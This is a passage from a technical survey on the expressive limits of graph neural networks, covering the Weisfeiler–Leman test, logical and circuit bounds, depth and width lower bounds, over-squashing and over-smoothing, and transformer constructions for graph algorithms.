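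Their examples are also weaker than they look. The usual method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. But the prompt must contain both matrices, so *N* is at least 2*n*², and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴. By their own estimate, one pass does more work than the task requires. Another example asks how many sentences of *k* tokens one can form from a vocabulary of *n* tokens. The answer is *n*ᵏ, which a short calculation can give without listing the sentences.

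For the travelling salesperson problem, they say that confirming a route through 20 cities is the shortest would require comparing about 10¹⁷ possible routes. A method that Held and Karp published in 1962 needs roughly 400 million steps. Some problems do take exponential time, as far as anyone knows, but no computer can solve large enough instances of them in practice.

Tools weaken the argument further. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever its transformer can do. Sikka and Sikka's list of cubic-time tasks includes the Floyd–Warshall method, which finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The model can write this method in fewer than ten lines of code, and the interpreter then does the cubic-time computation.

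An agent can check results in the same way. Programs such as Lean have checked many of the AI-written proofs of 2026, and the model's work per token does not limit how much they can check. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model. Their theorem therefore holds for a model that must answer in a few tokens without tools, but not for agents in general.

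## Proofs that message-passing networks cannot tell some graphs apart

Each node in a message-passing network combines its neighbours' states without identifying which neighbour sent which, so two different graphs can produce the same node states in every layer. The network then gives the same output for both graphs, and if the correct answers differ, one output is wrong. This limit applies even to graphs with six nodes and requires no unproved assumptions, whereas most limits on transformers concern long inputs and some depend on such assumptions.

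### Colouring a ring and two triangles

The WL test, which Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. Each node's first colour represents its features, and if the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both match. After each round, the test counts the nodes of each colour in the two graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs are different. If the number of colours stops growing before that happens, the test is inconclusive.

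One round is enough to separate a path of four nodes from a star with a centre and three outer nodes. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two neighbours. The star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three.

The test cannot tell a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, although the ring is connected and the pair is not. Each graph has six nodes and six edges, and all twelve nodes start white. In the first round, every node is white and has two white neighbours, so every node turns the same new colour, say grey. Every later round works the same way, so all twelve nodes always share one colour.

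The problem also affects connected graphs. In *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, Fan Yang (2026) gives the example of the triangular prism, which is two triangles with an edge between each pair of matching corners, and K₃,₃, which is two groups of three nodes with an edge between every two nodes from different groups. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour, even though the prism has two triangles and K₃,₃ has none.

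The same problem occurs with some real molecules. Decalin consists of two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two rings of five carbon atoms with a bond between them. Both have ten carbon and 18 hydrogen atoms. Each molecule has two carbons with three carbon neighbours (*a*), four carbons next to those (*b*) and four others (*c*). Every *a* is next to one *a* and two *b*s, every *b* is next to an *a* and a *c*, and every *c* is next to a *b* and another *c*. The colour counts are therefore the same in every round. The hydrogens don't distinguish the molecules either, because every *a* has one and every other carbon has two.

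### Why no message-passing network does better

*How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu et al., 2019) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris et al., 2019) proved that a message-passing network can distinguish two graphs only if the WL test can. They show that two nodes with the same colour after *t* rounds of the test have the same state after *t* layers of the network.

1. Before the first layer, nodes of the same colour have the same features and therefore the same state.
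2. Suppose the claim is true after *t* rounds, and two nodes have the same colour after round *t* + 1. Then they had the same colour after round *t*, and the collections of their neighbours' colours matched. By the claim for *t*, the two nodes have the same state, and the collections of their neighbours' states match.
3. Layer *t* + 1 applies the same functions, AGG and UPD, to both nodes. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so the claim is true after *t* + 1 rounds as well.

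To give one answer for a whole graph, the network combines the final states of all nodes using a function that ignores their order. If two graphs have the same colour counts, their collections of final states match too, so the network gives both graphs the same answer.

The proof holds for any functions AGG and UPD, even with unlimited numerical precision, so more width, layers or training data make no difference when nodes have no distinguishing features. In every layer, all twelve nodes in the ring and the triangles have the same vector, whatever its length. On a test set with equal numbers of the two graphs, any network that must label each graph as one or the other scores exactly 50 per cent, however it is trained.

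According to *Universality and invariance* (Peyré, 2026), message-passing networks with sufficiently flexible nonlinear functions can approximate every continuous function that gives equal values to any two graphs the networks cannot tell apart. Some researchers define graph networks through the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. Vasileiou and colleagues proved that such networks distinguish the same graphs as message passing if their filters are linear, so the usual designs do not avoid the limit.

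### Sums, averages and maxima

A network matches the WL test if its layers never give equal outputs in two situations that the test separates. Whether it can do this depends mainly on how it combines the neighbours' states. Suppose a red neighbour has state (1, 0) and a blue neighbour has state (0, 1):

| Neighbours | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red, one blue | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
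| Two red, two blue | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Two red, one blue | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 1) |

Averaging the neighbours' states preserves only the proportions of the colours, and taking the maximum preserves only which colours occur. Both lose even more on graphs without node features, because the average or maximum of identical states is that same state. All nodes therefore stay in identical states, and the network cannot distinguish a six-node ring from a six-node star.

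Different sets of neighbour states can also have the same sum. The states 2, 2 and 5 add up to 9, and so do 3, 3 and 3. To tell such sets apart, the network has to encode the states before adding them. If no node has more than nine neighbours, the network can encode three colours as 1, 10 and 100. A sum of 102 then means two neighbours of the first colour and one of the third.

Xu and colleagues built this idea into a design called the graph isomorphism network (GIN), whose layers compute

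$$x_u' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\varepsilon)\,x_u + \sum_{v \in N(u)} x_v\Big)$$

where MLP is a small neural network that can recode the result for the next layer. The number ε separates a node's own state from its neighbours' states. Without it, a node of colour 1 with a neighbour of colour 10 gives 11, and so does a node of colour 10 with a neighbour of colour 1. With ε = 0.5, the results are 11.5 and 16. With enough layers, a GIN can distinguish every pair of graphs that the WL test distinguishes. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, write several common designs in one notation, which shows how close they are. GIN adds up the neighbours' states, the standard GraphSAGE layer averages them, and a graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each one according to the degrees of the two nodes.

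Matching the test exactly can take a lot of precision. With 1,000 colours and up to 100 neighbours, the code above needs 1,000 digits in base 101, or about 6,700 bits. Any code that covers all possible collections needs at least 480 bits. But a single graph with 1,000 nodes contains at most 1,000 different collections, so 10-bit labels would be enough if the network could choose them to suit the graph. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between simulations that work for every input and simulations that depend on the graph, and studies the resources each needs when messages have a bounded size.

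Distinguishing two graphs can also mean giving them outputs that differ only in the tenth decimal place. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, asks for more. His network, FSW-GNN, matches the WL test and satisfies

$$c\,\rho(G,H) \;\le\; \lVert F(G)-F(H)\rVert \;\le\; C\,\rho(G,H)$$

where *F* is the network's output, ρ is a measure of how different two graphs are, and *c* and *C* are positive constants. Graphs that are far apart by this measure therefore get clearly different outputs.

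### Triangles, trees and two variables

The ring contains no triangle and the other graph contains two, so no message-passing network can detect or count triangles when the nodes have no features. These networks also can't count the separate pieces of a graph.

After *t* layers, a node's state in a message-passing network depends on its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on for *t* steps. These steps form a tree in which the same node may appear many times, because a path can turn back. In both example graphs, every node has two neighbours, so the tree from any node has 1, 2, 4 and then 8 nodes at successive levels.

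Zdeněk Dvořák proved in 2010 that the WL test fails to separate two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Dell, Grohe and Rattan proved it again in 2018 by a different method. A homomorphism from a pattern to a graph assigns a graph node to each pattern node so that adjacent nodes go to adjacent nodes, and several pattern nodes may go to the same graph node. A path of three nodes has 24 homomorphisms into the ring and 24 into the two triangles, because in each graph there are six choices for the middle node and two for each end. A triangle, which is not a tree, has none into the ring and 12 into the two triangles.

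Neil Immerman and Eric Lander proved in 1990 that the WL test fails to separate two graphs exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of two-variable counting logic. This is first-order logic on graphs with added quantifiers such as "there are at least three nodes *y*", limited to two variables, *x* and *y*, which a formula may reuse. For example, a formula can express that *x* has at least two neighbours *y* that each have at least three neighbours, by reusing *x* for the neighbours of *y*. Expressing that a graph contains a triangle takes a third variable, because the three nodes must all be adjacent to one another.

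Pablo Barceló and colleagues, in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), asked which of these properties a single network can compute on graphs of every size. A layer can check a counting condition with two hidden units. If *s* neighbours have a property, then

$$\max(0,\,s-1)-\max(0,\,s-2)$$

is 1 if *s* is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. For the example above, the first layer marks nodes with at least three neighbours, and the second checks which nodes have at least two marked neighbours.

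Plain message passing cannot compute every property in the two-variable counting logic. For example, "there is a red node somewhere in the graph" needs only one variable, but a node receives no information from parts of the graph it isn't connected to. Barceló and colleagues proved that, of the node properties that first-order logic can define, these networks compute exactly those expressible with quantifiers that range only over a node's neighbours. If each layer also gives every node a sum over the whole graph, the networks can compute every property in the two-variable counting logic.

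### A shared circuit class

Martin Grohe proved in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that message-passing networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute only functions in TC0. A single pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision has the same upper bound. Grohe's theorem allows arbitrary real weights, the usual activation functions, and a different network for each graph size. For a single network used on all graph sizes, with rational weights and piecewise linear activations, the bound is uniform TC0.

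Message passing can compute much less than that bound allows. A circuit can detect a triangle among six nodes with 20 AND gates, one for each group of three nodes, and an OR gate. Its inputs are numbered, so one of the AND gates can check whether nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all adjacent. Grohe proved that networks compute exactly the functions in TC0 if they use random numbers as node identifiers and sum over the whole graph in each layer.

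Graph networks therefore have two kinds of limit. The WL limit comes from nodes that look alike, so giving nodes identifiers removes it. It does not apply to a transformer that reads a graph as a list of edges such as "1–2, 2–3", because the list names the nodes. The TC0 limit comes from the fixed number of layers, so it remains even when nodes have identifiers.

The TC0 limit applies to deciding whether two nodes are connected, because permutation tracking is a special case of that problem. Given a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, we can draw five nodes for the starting places and five more after each move, with an edge from each place to the place where the object there goes next. The object that starts in place 1 ends in place 3 exactly when the first node in the starting row is connected to the third node in the last row. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no graph network with a fixed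 number of layers can decide connectivity for graphs of every size, even with identifiers. Separate proofs address how far information can travel in a given number of layers.

### Stronger tests and their cost

The most direct way past the WL limit is to colour groups of nodes. A network can keep a state for every ordered pair (*u*, *v*) and update it using the paired states of (*u*, *w*) and (*w*, *v*) for every node *w*. One update counts the nodes adjacent to both *u* and *v*. Two adjacent nodes have no common neighbour in the ring and one in a triangle, so the pair states differ after one update.

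Theorists call the sequence of tests the WL hierarchy and its levels *k*-WL, but they number the levels in two ways. In most graph learning papers, 1-WL and 2-WL have the same power, and colouring pairs as above has the power of 3-WL. Complexity theorists usually call that level 2-WL and number the higher levels one lower too. In their numbering, *k*-WL has the same power as the counting logic with *k* + 1 variables (Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer, 2024, *Computational Complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension*).

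Memory is the main obstacle to storing a state for every pair or triple of nodes. If each state has 64 four-byte numbers and the graph has 1,000 nodes, message passing stores 256 kilobytes per layer. Storing a state for every pair takes 256 megabytes, and storing one for every triple takes 256 gigabytes.

Colouring pairs of nodes also fails to distinguish some graphs. The standard example is the rook graph and the Shrikhande graph, which have 16 nodes each. In the rook graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 board, and two squares are adjacent if they share a row or column. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours, and every two nodes have exactly two common neighbours. An update therefore gives the same counts for every adjacent pair and the same counts for every non-adjacent pair, so the two graphs keep matching colours. The graphs are different, however, because the rook graph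 contains eight groups of four mutually adjacent nodes, one for each row and column, and the Shrikhande graph contains none.

Fan Yang distinguishes the rook graph from the Shrikhande graph by running the same test on pairs of edges. If *ab* and *cd* are edges without a common node, up to four edges can connect them: *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. All four exist only if *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are mutually adjacent. The rook graph has eight such groups of four nodes, and each contains six ordered pairs of separate edges, so the graph has 48 ordered pairs with four edges between them. The Shrikhande graph has none. The method separated 359 of the 400 pairs of graphs in BREC, a benchmark of graphs that are hard to tell apart, and an untrained network of the same design gave identical results. Running the test on single edges, however, is strictly weaker than the ordinary WL test.

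No fixed level of the hierarchy can tell all graphs apart. In *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) constructed, for each *k*, a pair of different graphs that agree on every property expressible with *k* variables. The number of nodes in these graphs is proportional to *k*. A fixed level is enough for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer proved in 2017 that colouring triples of nodes identifies all of them. The bonds of most molecules form planar graphs.

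The number of rounds also matters, because each round corresponds to a layer. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (2026) proves that the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of nodes *n* for colouring pairs, and to *n*² for colouring triples. Grohe, Lichter and colleagues (2023) proved in *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* that colouring groups of *k* nodes can take on the order of *n* to the power *k*/2 rounds. For triples this is *n*¹·⁵, or about 32,000 rounds for 1,000 nodes if the constant factor is 1.

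For each fixed level, an ordinary program can run the test in polynomial time. Grohe proved in the 1990s that deciding whether the test separates two graphs is P-complete, even at the lowest level, so it probably has no fast parallel method. Lichter and colleagues proved that when the level *k* is part of the input, deciding whether *k*-WL fails to separate two graphs is co-NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. They also expected every algorithm to need an exponent proportional to *k*, and suggested that a proof might rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its strong version. AI systems have since refuted both.

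OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of new results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists one family of results on the computational complexity of WL refinement. Results about running time can change how long the stronger tests are known to take, but not which graphs message-passing networks cannot tell apart.

### Cheaper additions

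Subgraph networks run ordinary message passing on several altered copies of the graph. One version makes a copy for each node and marks that node, which requires *n* runs of the network. In a marked copy of the ring, the marked node has two neighbours, two nodes at distance two and one at distance three, and the colours soon reflect this. In the two triangles, three nodes never receive any information about the mark. Fabrizio Frasca and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks with one copy per node are no stronger than colouring pairs, so they also cannot tell the rook and Shrikhande graphs apart.

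Another option is to compute numbers that describe the graph's structure beforehand and attach them to the nodes. The number of triangles containing each node separates the ring from the two triangles. So does the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after three steps, which is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in the ring. Neither number separates the rook and Shrikhande graphs. This method adds little computation when the network runs, but a person has to know which patterns matter.

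Franco, Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Message-passing graph persistence*, add features from topology. They build the graph edge by edge and record when pieces merge and loops appear. This finds one piece and one loop in the ring, and two pieces and two loops in the triangles, without using node names. In their method, the network updates its node states at every stage, and the updated states become part of the record. The method outperformed other topological features on most of the datasets they tested.

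Eigenvectors of a graph's matrix can describe where a node lies in the graph, much as position encodings do in a transformer. But Vasileiou and colleagues explain that these eigenvectors are not unique. If *v* is an eigenvector, so is −*v*, and a network should give the same answer for both.

Sverdlov studied networks whose nodes have positions in space, such as the atoms of a molecule. A network that uses only the distances along the edges can confuse two shapes of the same molecule, because a chain can bend at its joints without changing these distances. It can reliably tell shapes apart only if these distances determine the whole shape. A network that also passes directions between nodes, and rotates them when the molecule rotates, can separate almost all shapes if the graph is connected.

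Giving each node a random identifier takes little computation and greatly increases what a message-passing network can compute in theory. The identifiers are random numbers, and the network passes lists of them along the edges. Suppose the nodes of a triangle get the numbers 7, 2 and 9. Node 7 receives node 2's list of neighbours, 7 and 9. Since 9 is also a neighbour of node 7, the three nodes form a triangle. With 32-bit numbers, the chance that any two of 1,000 nodes get the same one is about one in 8,600. Ralph Abboud and colleagues proved in 2021 that message-passing networks with such random features can approximate any function on graphs of a fixed size. But drawing different numbers for the same graph can change the output. Averaging over 100 draws reduces this variation and takes 100 times the computation. The network also has to learn from training data that the numbers themselves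 carry no meaning.

Graph transformers let every node attend to every other node. Attention alone is weaker than message passing because it ignores the edges. If all nodes start with the same vector, every weighted average is that vector again, and a ring gives the same output as a star. Designers therefore have to add information about the graph's structure. Graphormer, which Navuluru and colleagues describe, adds the nodes' degrees to their vectors and adjusts each attention score by a term that depends on the shortest path between the two nodes. These distances separate the six-node ring from the two triangles, because the distances from any node in the ring are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, whereas each node in the triangles cannot reach three of the others. But distances alone cannot separate the rook graph from the Shrikhande graph, because every node in both has six others at distance 1 and nine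 at distance 2.

For a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Separates the ring from two triangles | Separates the rook and Shrikhande graphs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | No | No | About *m* messages per layer |
| States for pairs of nodes | Yes | No | *n*² states, about *n*³ operations per layer |
| States for pairs of edges | Yes | Yes | *m*² states, about *m*³ operations per layer |
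| One marked copy per node | Yes | No | *n* runs of the network |
| Triangle counts as features | Yes | No | Someone must choose the features |
| Random identifiers | Yes | Yes | Answers vary with the draw |
| Attention with shortest-path distances | Yes | No | About *n*² operations per layer |

### How often the test fails

The examples so far are unusually symmetric. László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved in 1980 that colour refinement tells almost all graphs apart. If a coin flip decides whether each pair of nodes is joined by an edge, the chance that colour refinement fails goes to zero as the number of nodes grows.

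A rough calculation for a random graph with 1,000 nodes shows why. The average node has about 500 neighbours, and most have between 470 and 530. The first round therefore produces about 60 common colours, and around 25 nodes have exactly 500 neighbours. To keep the same colour in the second round, two nodes must have the same number of neighbours of every colour. The chance that they match on a colour shared by 25 nodes is about one in nine, and the chance that any two of the 1,000 nodes match on all 60 or so colours is far below one in a trillion. After two rounds, nearly every such graph has a different colour for each node, so the colours work as identifiers.

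Node features such as atom types or the text of a web page have the same effect on less random graphs, because they make most nodes different from the start. Experiments are needed to show whether a network gains anything in practice from being more powerful than the WL test. But we can infer little from an average over all graphs about a collection of regular ones, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. There are 510,489 different connected graphs with 20 nodes and three neighbours per node, and without node features a message-passing network computes the same output for all of them.

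## Proofs about depth, width and distance in graph networks

If every node has its own identifier, a message-passing network can distinguish graphs that the WL test cannot. But information still travels only one edge per layer, so after *d* layers a node's state depends only on nodes within *d* edges of it. On a path of 1,000 nodes, the network needs 999 layers before the state at one end can depend on the node at the other end, whatever its weights are.

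Unlimited width and enough layers remove this obstacle. Each node starts with a list of its own edges and adds its neighbours' lists in every layer. Once the number of layers equals the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, every node has a description of the whole graph. Loukas (2019) proved in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* that such a network can compute anything a computer program can, provided the graph is connected and the layers can compute any function. But listing 5,000 edges among 1,000 nodes takes 100,000 bits, or 6,250 16-bit numbers, at every node.

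### Bounds from distributed computing

Loukas obtained bounds for narrower networks from the theory of distributed algorithms, in which computers exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. One standard model, CONGEST, limits each message to *b* bits. A message-passing layer is one such round. The message along an edge depends on the states and identifiers of the two nodes it joins, so the sender can transmit its own state and identifier, and the receiver can compute the message. If the graph has *n* nodes and a network of width *w* stores *w* numbers of *p* bits at each node, this takes *wp* + log₂ *n* bits. If a task needs *d* rounds with messages of this size, no network of width *w* with fewer than *d* layers can solve it.

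Many lower bounds on the number of rounds come from a two-person puzzle. Alice and Bob each hold a string of *q* bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 at the same position. Any deterministic procedure requires them to exchange at least *q* bits in the worst case. In 2016 Abboud, Censor-Hillel and Khoury turned this puzzle into a graph. Alice's bits decide which edges exist in one half of the graph, Bob's bits do the same for the other half, and the number of edges joining the halves is proportional to log *q*. The graph's diameter is at least five if both strings have a 1 at the same position, and smaller otherwise.

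Alice can run a graph network on her half and Bob on his, as long as they tell each other the states at the ends of the joining edges in every layer. The diameter the network computes gives them the answer to the puzzle, so *q* bits must have crossed between the halves. Suppose the strings have a million bits, 40 edges join the halves, and the width is 100 with 20 bits per number. Each joining edge then carries 2,020 bits each way, or 161,600 bits per layer in total, so the network needs at least seven layers. The difficulty comes from the amount of information that must cross, since all nodes in this graph are close together.

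Loukas lists bounds of this type for a dozen tasks. The last column of the table below sets all unknown constant factors to 1, so it gives only a rough idea of the size.

| Task | Requirement, up to a constant factor | Layers for a million nodes at width 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a cycle of a given odd length, 5 or more | *dw* ≥ *n*/log *n* | 500 |
| Finding a cycle of a given even length, 4 or more | *dw* ≥ √*n*/log *n* | 1 |
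| Computing the diameter exactly | *dw* ≥ *n*/log *n* | 500 |
| Computing the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | *dw* ≥ √*n*/log *n* | 1 |
| Approximating a shortest path or minimum spanning tree; checking whether a marked subgraph is connected | *d*√*w* ≥ √*n*/log *n* | 5 |
| Finding the largest set of nodes with no edges between them | *d* ≥ *n*²/(log *n*)² if *w* is fixed | 2.5 billion |

Each bound means that the network fails on some graph of that size, but it may still succeed on typical graphs. The bounds hold even when nodes have identifiers and layers can compute any function, so they also apply to weaker networks. They don't cover networks that end with a function of all the node states. For those, one layer is enough in principle, because each node can record its neighbours and the final function can reconstruct the whole graph and compute the answer from it.

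Loukas also trained 240 networks to detect cycles of length four in graphs of 8 to 44 nodes. The best ones were perfect on graphs of up to 16 nodes, but none exceeded 95 per cent on larger graphs. Accuracy depended on the product of depth and width, and it made little difference which of the two was larger. This trend agrees with the theory, but the theorem cannot explain the failures, because it requires a product of only about 1 for 44 nodes and the networks had products between 10 and 400. A more likely cause is training, which used 1,000 graphs per size.

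### How influence fades with distance

Even if a network has enough layers for a message to reach a node, the message may lose almost all of its effect on the way. Alon and Yahav named this over-squashing in 2021, because the number of messages that reach a node can grow exponentially with the number of layers while the node's vector stays the same length.

Topping and colleagues made this precise in 2022 by asking how much a node's final state changes when a distant node's input changes. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended their result to vectors of any length. For *m* layers,

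$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_v^{(m)}}{\partial x_u^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; (c\,\theta\,w)^m\,(S^m)_{vu}$$

Here *θ* is the largest weight, *w* is the width, and *c* is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for max(0, *z*). The matrix *S* contains the factor by which the network scales each message. In a simple GCN, the factor for an edge between nodes with *a* and *b* neighbours is 1/√(*ab*). The entry (*S*ᵐ)ᵥᵤ is the sum, over all *m*-step walks from *u* to *v*, of the product of the factors along each walk.

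In a binary tree with ten levels below the root, the root has two neighbours, each leaf has one, and every other node has three. In a ten-layer network, a given leaf can influence the root through only one walk of ten steps. The walk's factors are 1/√3 for the edge at the leaf, 1/3 for each of the next eight edges, and 1/√6 for the edge at the root, and their product is about 1/28,000. If *cθw* is 1, changing the leaf's input by one unit changes the root's state by at most that much. A 16-bit number near 1 can change only in steps of about 1/1,000, so rounding may erase the leaf's influence. With 20 levels and 20 layers, the product is about one in 1.6 billion, which is too small to affect even a 32-bit number near 1.

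This bound depends on the size of the weights. If *cθw* is 3, the first factor is 59,049 and the bound no longer restricts anything. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that larger weights also amplify messages from nearby nodes, so distant nodes still have exponentially less influence than nearby ones. A network that adds up its neighbours' states without scaling them, as GIN does, avoids the shrinking factors, but the root must then fit information from 1,024 leaves into one vector. If the task needs one bit from every leaf, a vector of 64 16-bit numbers is just large enough for ten levels and too small for eleven, whatever the weights.

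To test the theory, Di Giovanni and colleagues trained networks to copy a label from one node to another, using as many layers as the distance between the nodes. At distance 10, the matrix entry is about 1/38 for a ring with extra cross-links, 1/512 for a plain ring and 1/7,200 for a path attached to a tightly linked group. The path with the group was consistently the hardest for GIN, GraphSAGE, GCN and a graph network with attention, followed by the plain ring. At some distances, the same design was perfect on one graph and no better than guessing on another, so the number of layers alone cannot explain the failures. Wider GCNs succeeded at longer distances.

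### Commute time and resistance

Adding more layers than the distance between two nodes gives messages more routes, but Di Giovanni and colleagues proved that it also weakens the training signal reaching the early layers. If each layer multiplies that signal by 0.9, 100 layers shrink it by a factor of about 38,000, and the early layers barely learn. Di Giovanni and colleagues conjecture that for a given graph, and given limits on width and weights, there is a distance beyond which no number of layers is enough.

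They also found a measure of difficulty that does not depend on depth. The commute time between two nodes is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. Dividing it by twice the number of edges gives the effective resistance, the electrical resistance between the nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. In the binary tree, a round trip between the root and a leaf takes 40,920 steps on average. The tree has 2,046 edges, so the resistance is 10.

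The theorem concerns the difference between how strongly a node's final state depends on its own earlier states and how strongly it depends on those of another node, added up over all layers. The sum of this total for both directions is roughly proportional to the resistance between the two nodes. The result is an average, and it assumes that the weights are not too large and that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active.

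Resistance can be high between nodes that are only a few steps apart. Suppose a single edge joins two groups of 50 nodes, and every node is adjacent to all the others in its group. The resistance between two nodes in the same group is 0.04. Between typical nodes in different groups it is 1.08, or 27 times as much, although they are only three steps apart. Adding nine edges between other pairs of nodes in the two groups lowers the resistance between groups to about 0.14. Topping and colleagues had linked over-squashing to edges like the single one here, which have negative curvature, meaning roughly that the neighbourhoods at the two ends have few connections to each other. Their result covered only two steps of message passing.

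*How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) tested the link on molecular graphs with an artificial task that depended on pairs of atoms. The networks had 11 layers, enough for information from any two atoms to meet at a node between them. Their errors still increased with the commute time between the atoms.

### Over-smoothing

Over-smoothing is a different obstacle to depth, in which the states of all nodes become more and more alike. On a path of three nodes with the values 0, 0 and 9, let each node replace its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. One round gives 0, 3 and 4.5. The gap between the two ends halves in every round, and after ten rounds all three values are within 0.01 of 2.57. According to Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, no proof shows that this collapse is inevitable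 under realistic training. In their experiments, a common measure of the differences between neighbouring nodes grew sharply in GIN networks. In several other designs it shrank, but doubling the weight matrices made it grow instead. Partial smoothing can help if the nodes of each class converge to a value of their own before all the nodes become alike.

### Several problems under one name

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also argue that researchers should stop using the term "over-squashing", because it covers at least two problems that can occur separately. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph, like the single edge between the two groups. A computational bottleneck is a large number of messages ending up in one node's vector, and that number depends on the network's design as well as on the graph.

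Their main example is a grid, which has no narrow passage. Each node away from the border has four neighbours, so about 1.4 million walks of up to ten steps start there, but they end at only 221 different nodes. In a ten-layer GCN, a node five steps across and five steps up has 252 walks to the starting node. Each walk has a weight of 1/4¹⁰, so the node's influence is at most about 1/4,200 when *cθw* is 1. A node with 1,000 neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer, even without long distances. Conversely, a narrow passage does no harm if the task doesn't require information from the other side.

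A classical result shows that the resistance between opposite corners of a grid grows only with the logarithm of its side length, not in proportion to the side length as they claim. Commute time therefore predicts only mild difficulty on a grid, even though a network with just enough layers to reach the far corner is almost insensitive to it. The correction supports their view that no single measure captures every kind of difficulty.

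The distinction also separates limits of expressivity, which no choice of weights can overcome, from limits that depend on the weights. Reach is a limit of expressivity, as are Loukas's bounds on the information that can cross between two halves of a graph. The sensitivity bound limits only networks with small weights. It suggests that distant information will be hard to use, but doesn't prove that the network cannot compute the function.

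### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | Reach, and the total information that can cross a narrow passage | Resistance stays the same; gradients may vanish |
| More width | Bits per message; sensitivity to all nodes | Reach stays the same; risk of overfitting |
| Rewiring (adding edges) | Distances and resistance | More messages per node; blurs local structure |
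| Virtual node | Any two nodes are at most two steps apart | One vector must serve the whole graph |
| Full attention | Any two nodes are one step apart | About *n*² scores per layer; loses the graph unless the designer adds it |

Di Giovanni and colleagues explain why rewiring helps. Adding an edge never increases the resistance between two nodes, and a graph without narrow passages has low resistance everywhere. Their theory does not show which edges to add. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica warn that rewiring can relieve a topological bottleneck but worsen a computational one, because every new edge brings more messages. They cite a method in which the network instead learns to filter out messages. It improved performance without changing the graph, although too much filtering can cut off distant nodes completely.

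A virtual node is an extra node with an edge to every other node. In the binary tree, it lowers the resistance between the root and a leaf from 10 to at most 2. But a GCN scales down messages that pass through nodes with many neighbors, and the virtual node has 2,047, so the leaf's influence through it is still only about 1/5,000 when *cθw* is 1. A virtual node also does little to get around Loukas's bounds. Bob can add up the messages from his half to the virtual node and send Alice the total, so the virtual node counts as roughly one more edge between the halves.

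Full attention is an extreme form of rewiring that connects every node to every other. Navuluru and colleagues prove that, for layers whose messages depend only on the two nodes involved, a node can draw on the whole graph in one layer only if it has a direct connection to every node. A virtual node therefore needs two layers to do what attention does in one. For 1,000 nodes, attention computes a million scores per head, whereas message passing over 5,000 edges sends 10,000 messages. Each head still gives a node only one vector, so the limit on how much a single attention layer can look up also applies here.

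### Connectivity in logarithmic depth

Attention also lets a network take shortcuts that the graph does not contain. One standard parallel method for finding which nodes are connected repeatedly merges groups of nodes. Each node starts as its own group. In every round, each group flips a coin and picks a neighbouring group. If it gets tails and the neighbour gets heads, it joins the neighbour and takes its name. On average this removes at least a quarter of the groups that still have neighbours, so 1,000 nodes take about 24 rounds and a million take about 48. Attention lets nodes with the same group name exchange information directly, however far apart they are. A message-passing network cannot do this, because its messages follow the original edges. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, it needs hundreds of layers to find out whether the ring is complete.

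Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, proved that transformers can carry out such methods. Their proof builds on the link that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had established between transformers and networks of parallel machines. A transformer with about as many layers as the method has rounds can imitate it, using vectors somewhat longer than each machine's memory. For connectivity on an input of *N* tokens, depth proportional to log *N* is enough, and the vector length can be *N* raised to any small fixed power. The same depth is enough for finding cycles, checking whether a graph is planar and counting its separate pieces, if the transformer also has longer vectors or padding tokens. For shortest paths, their construction needs vectors longer than √*N*. All of these constructions allow the position-wise networks to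 compute any function, so those networks may need to be very large.

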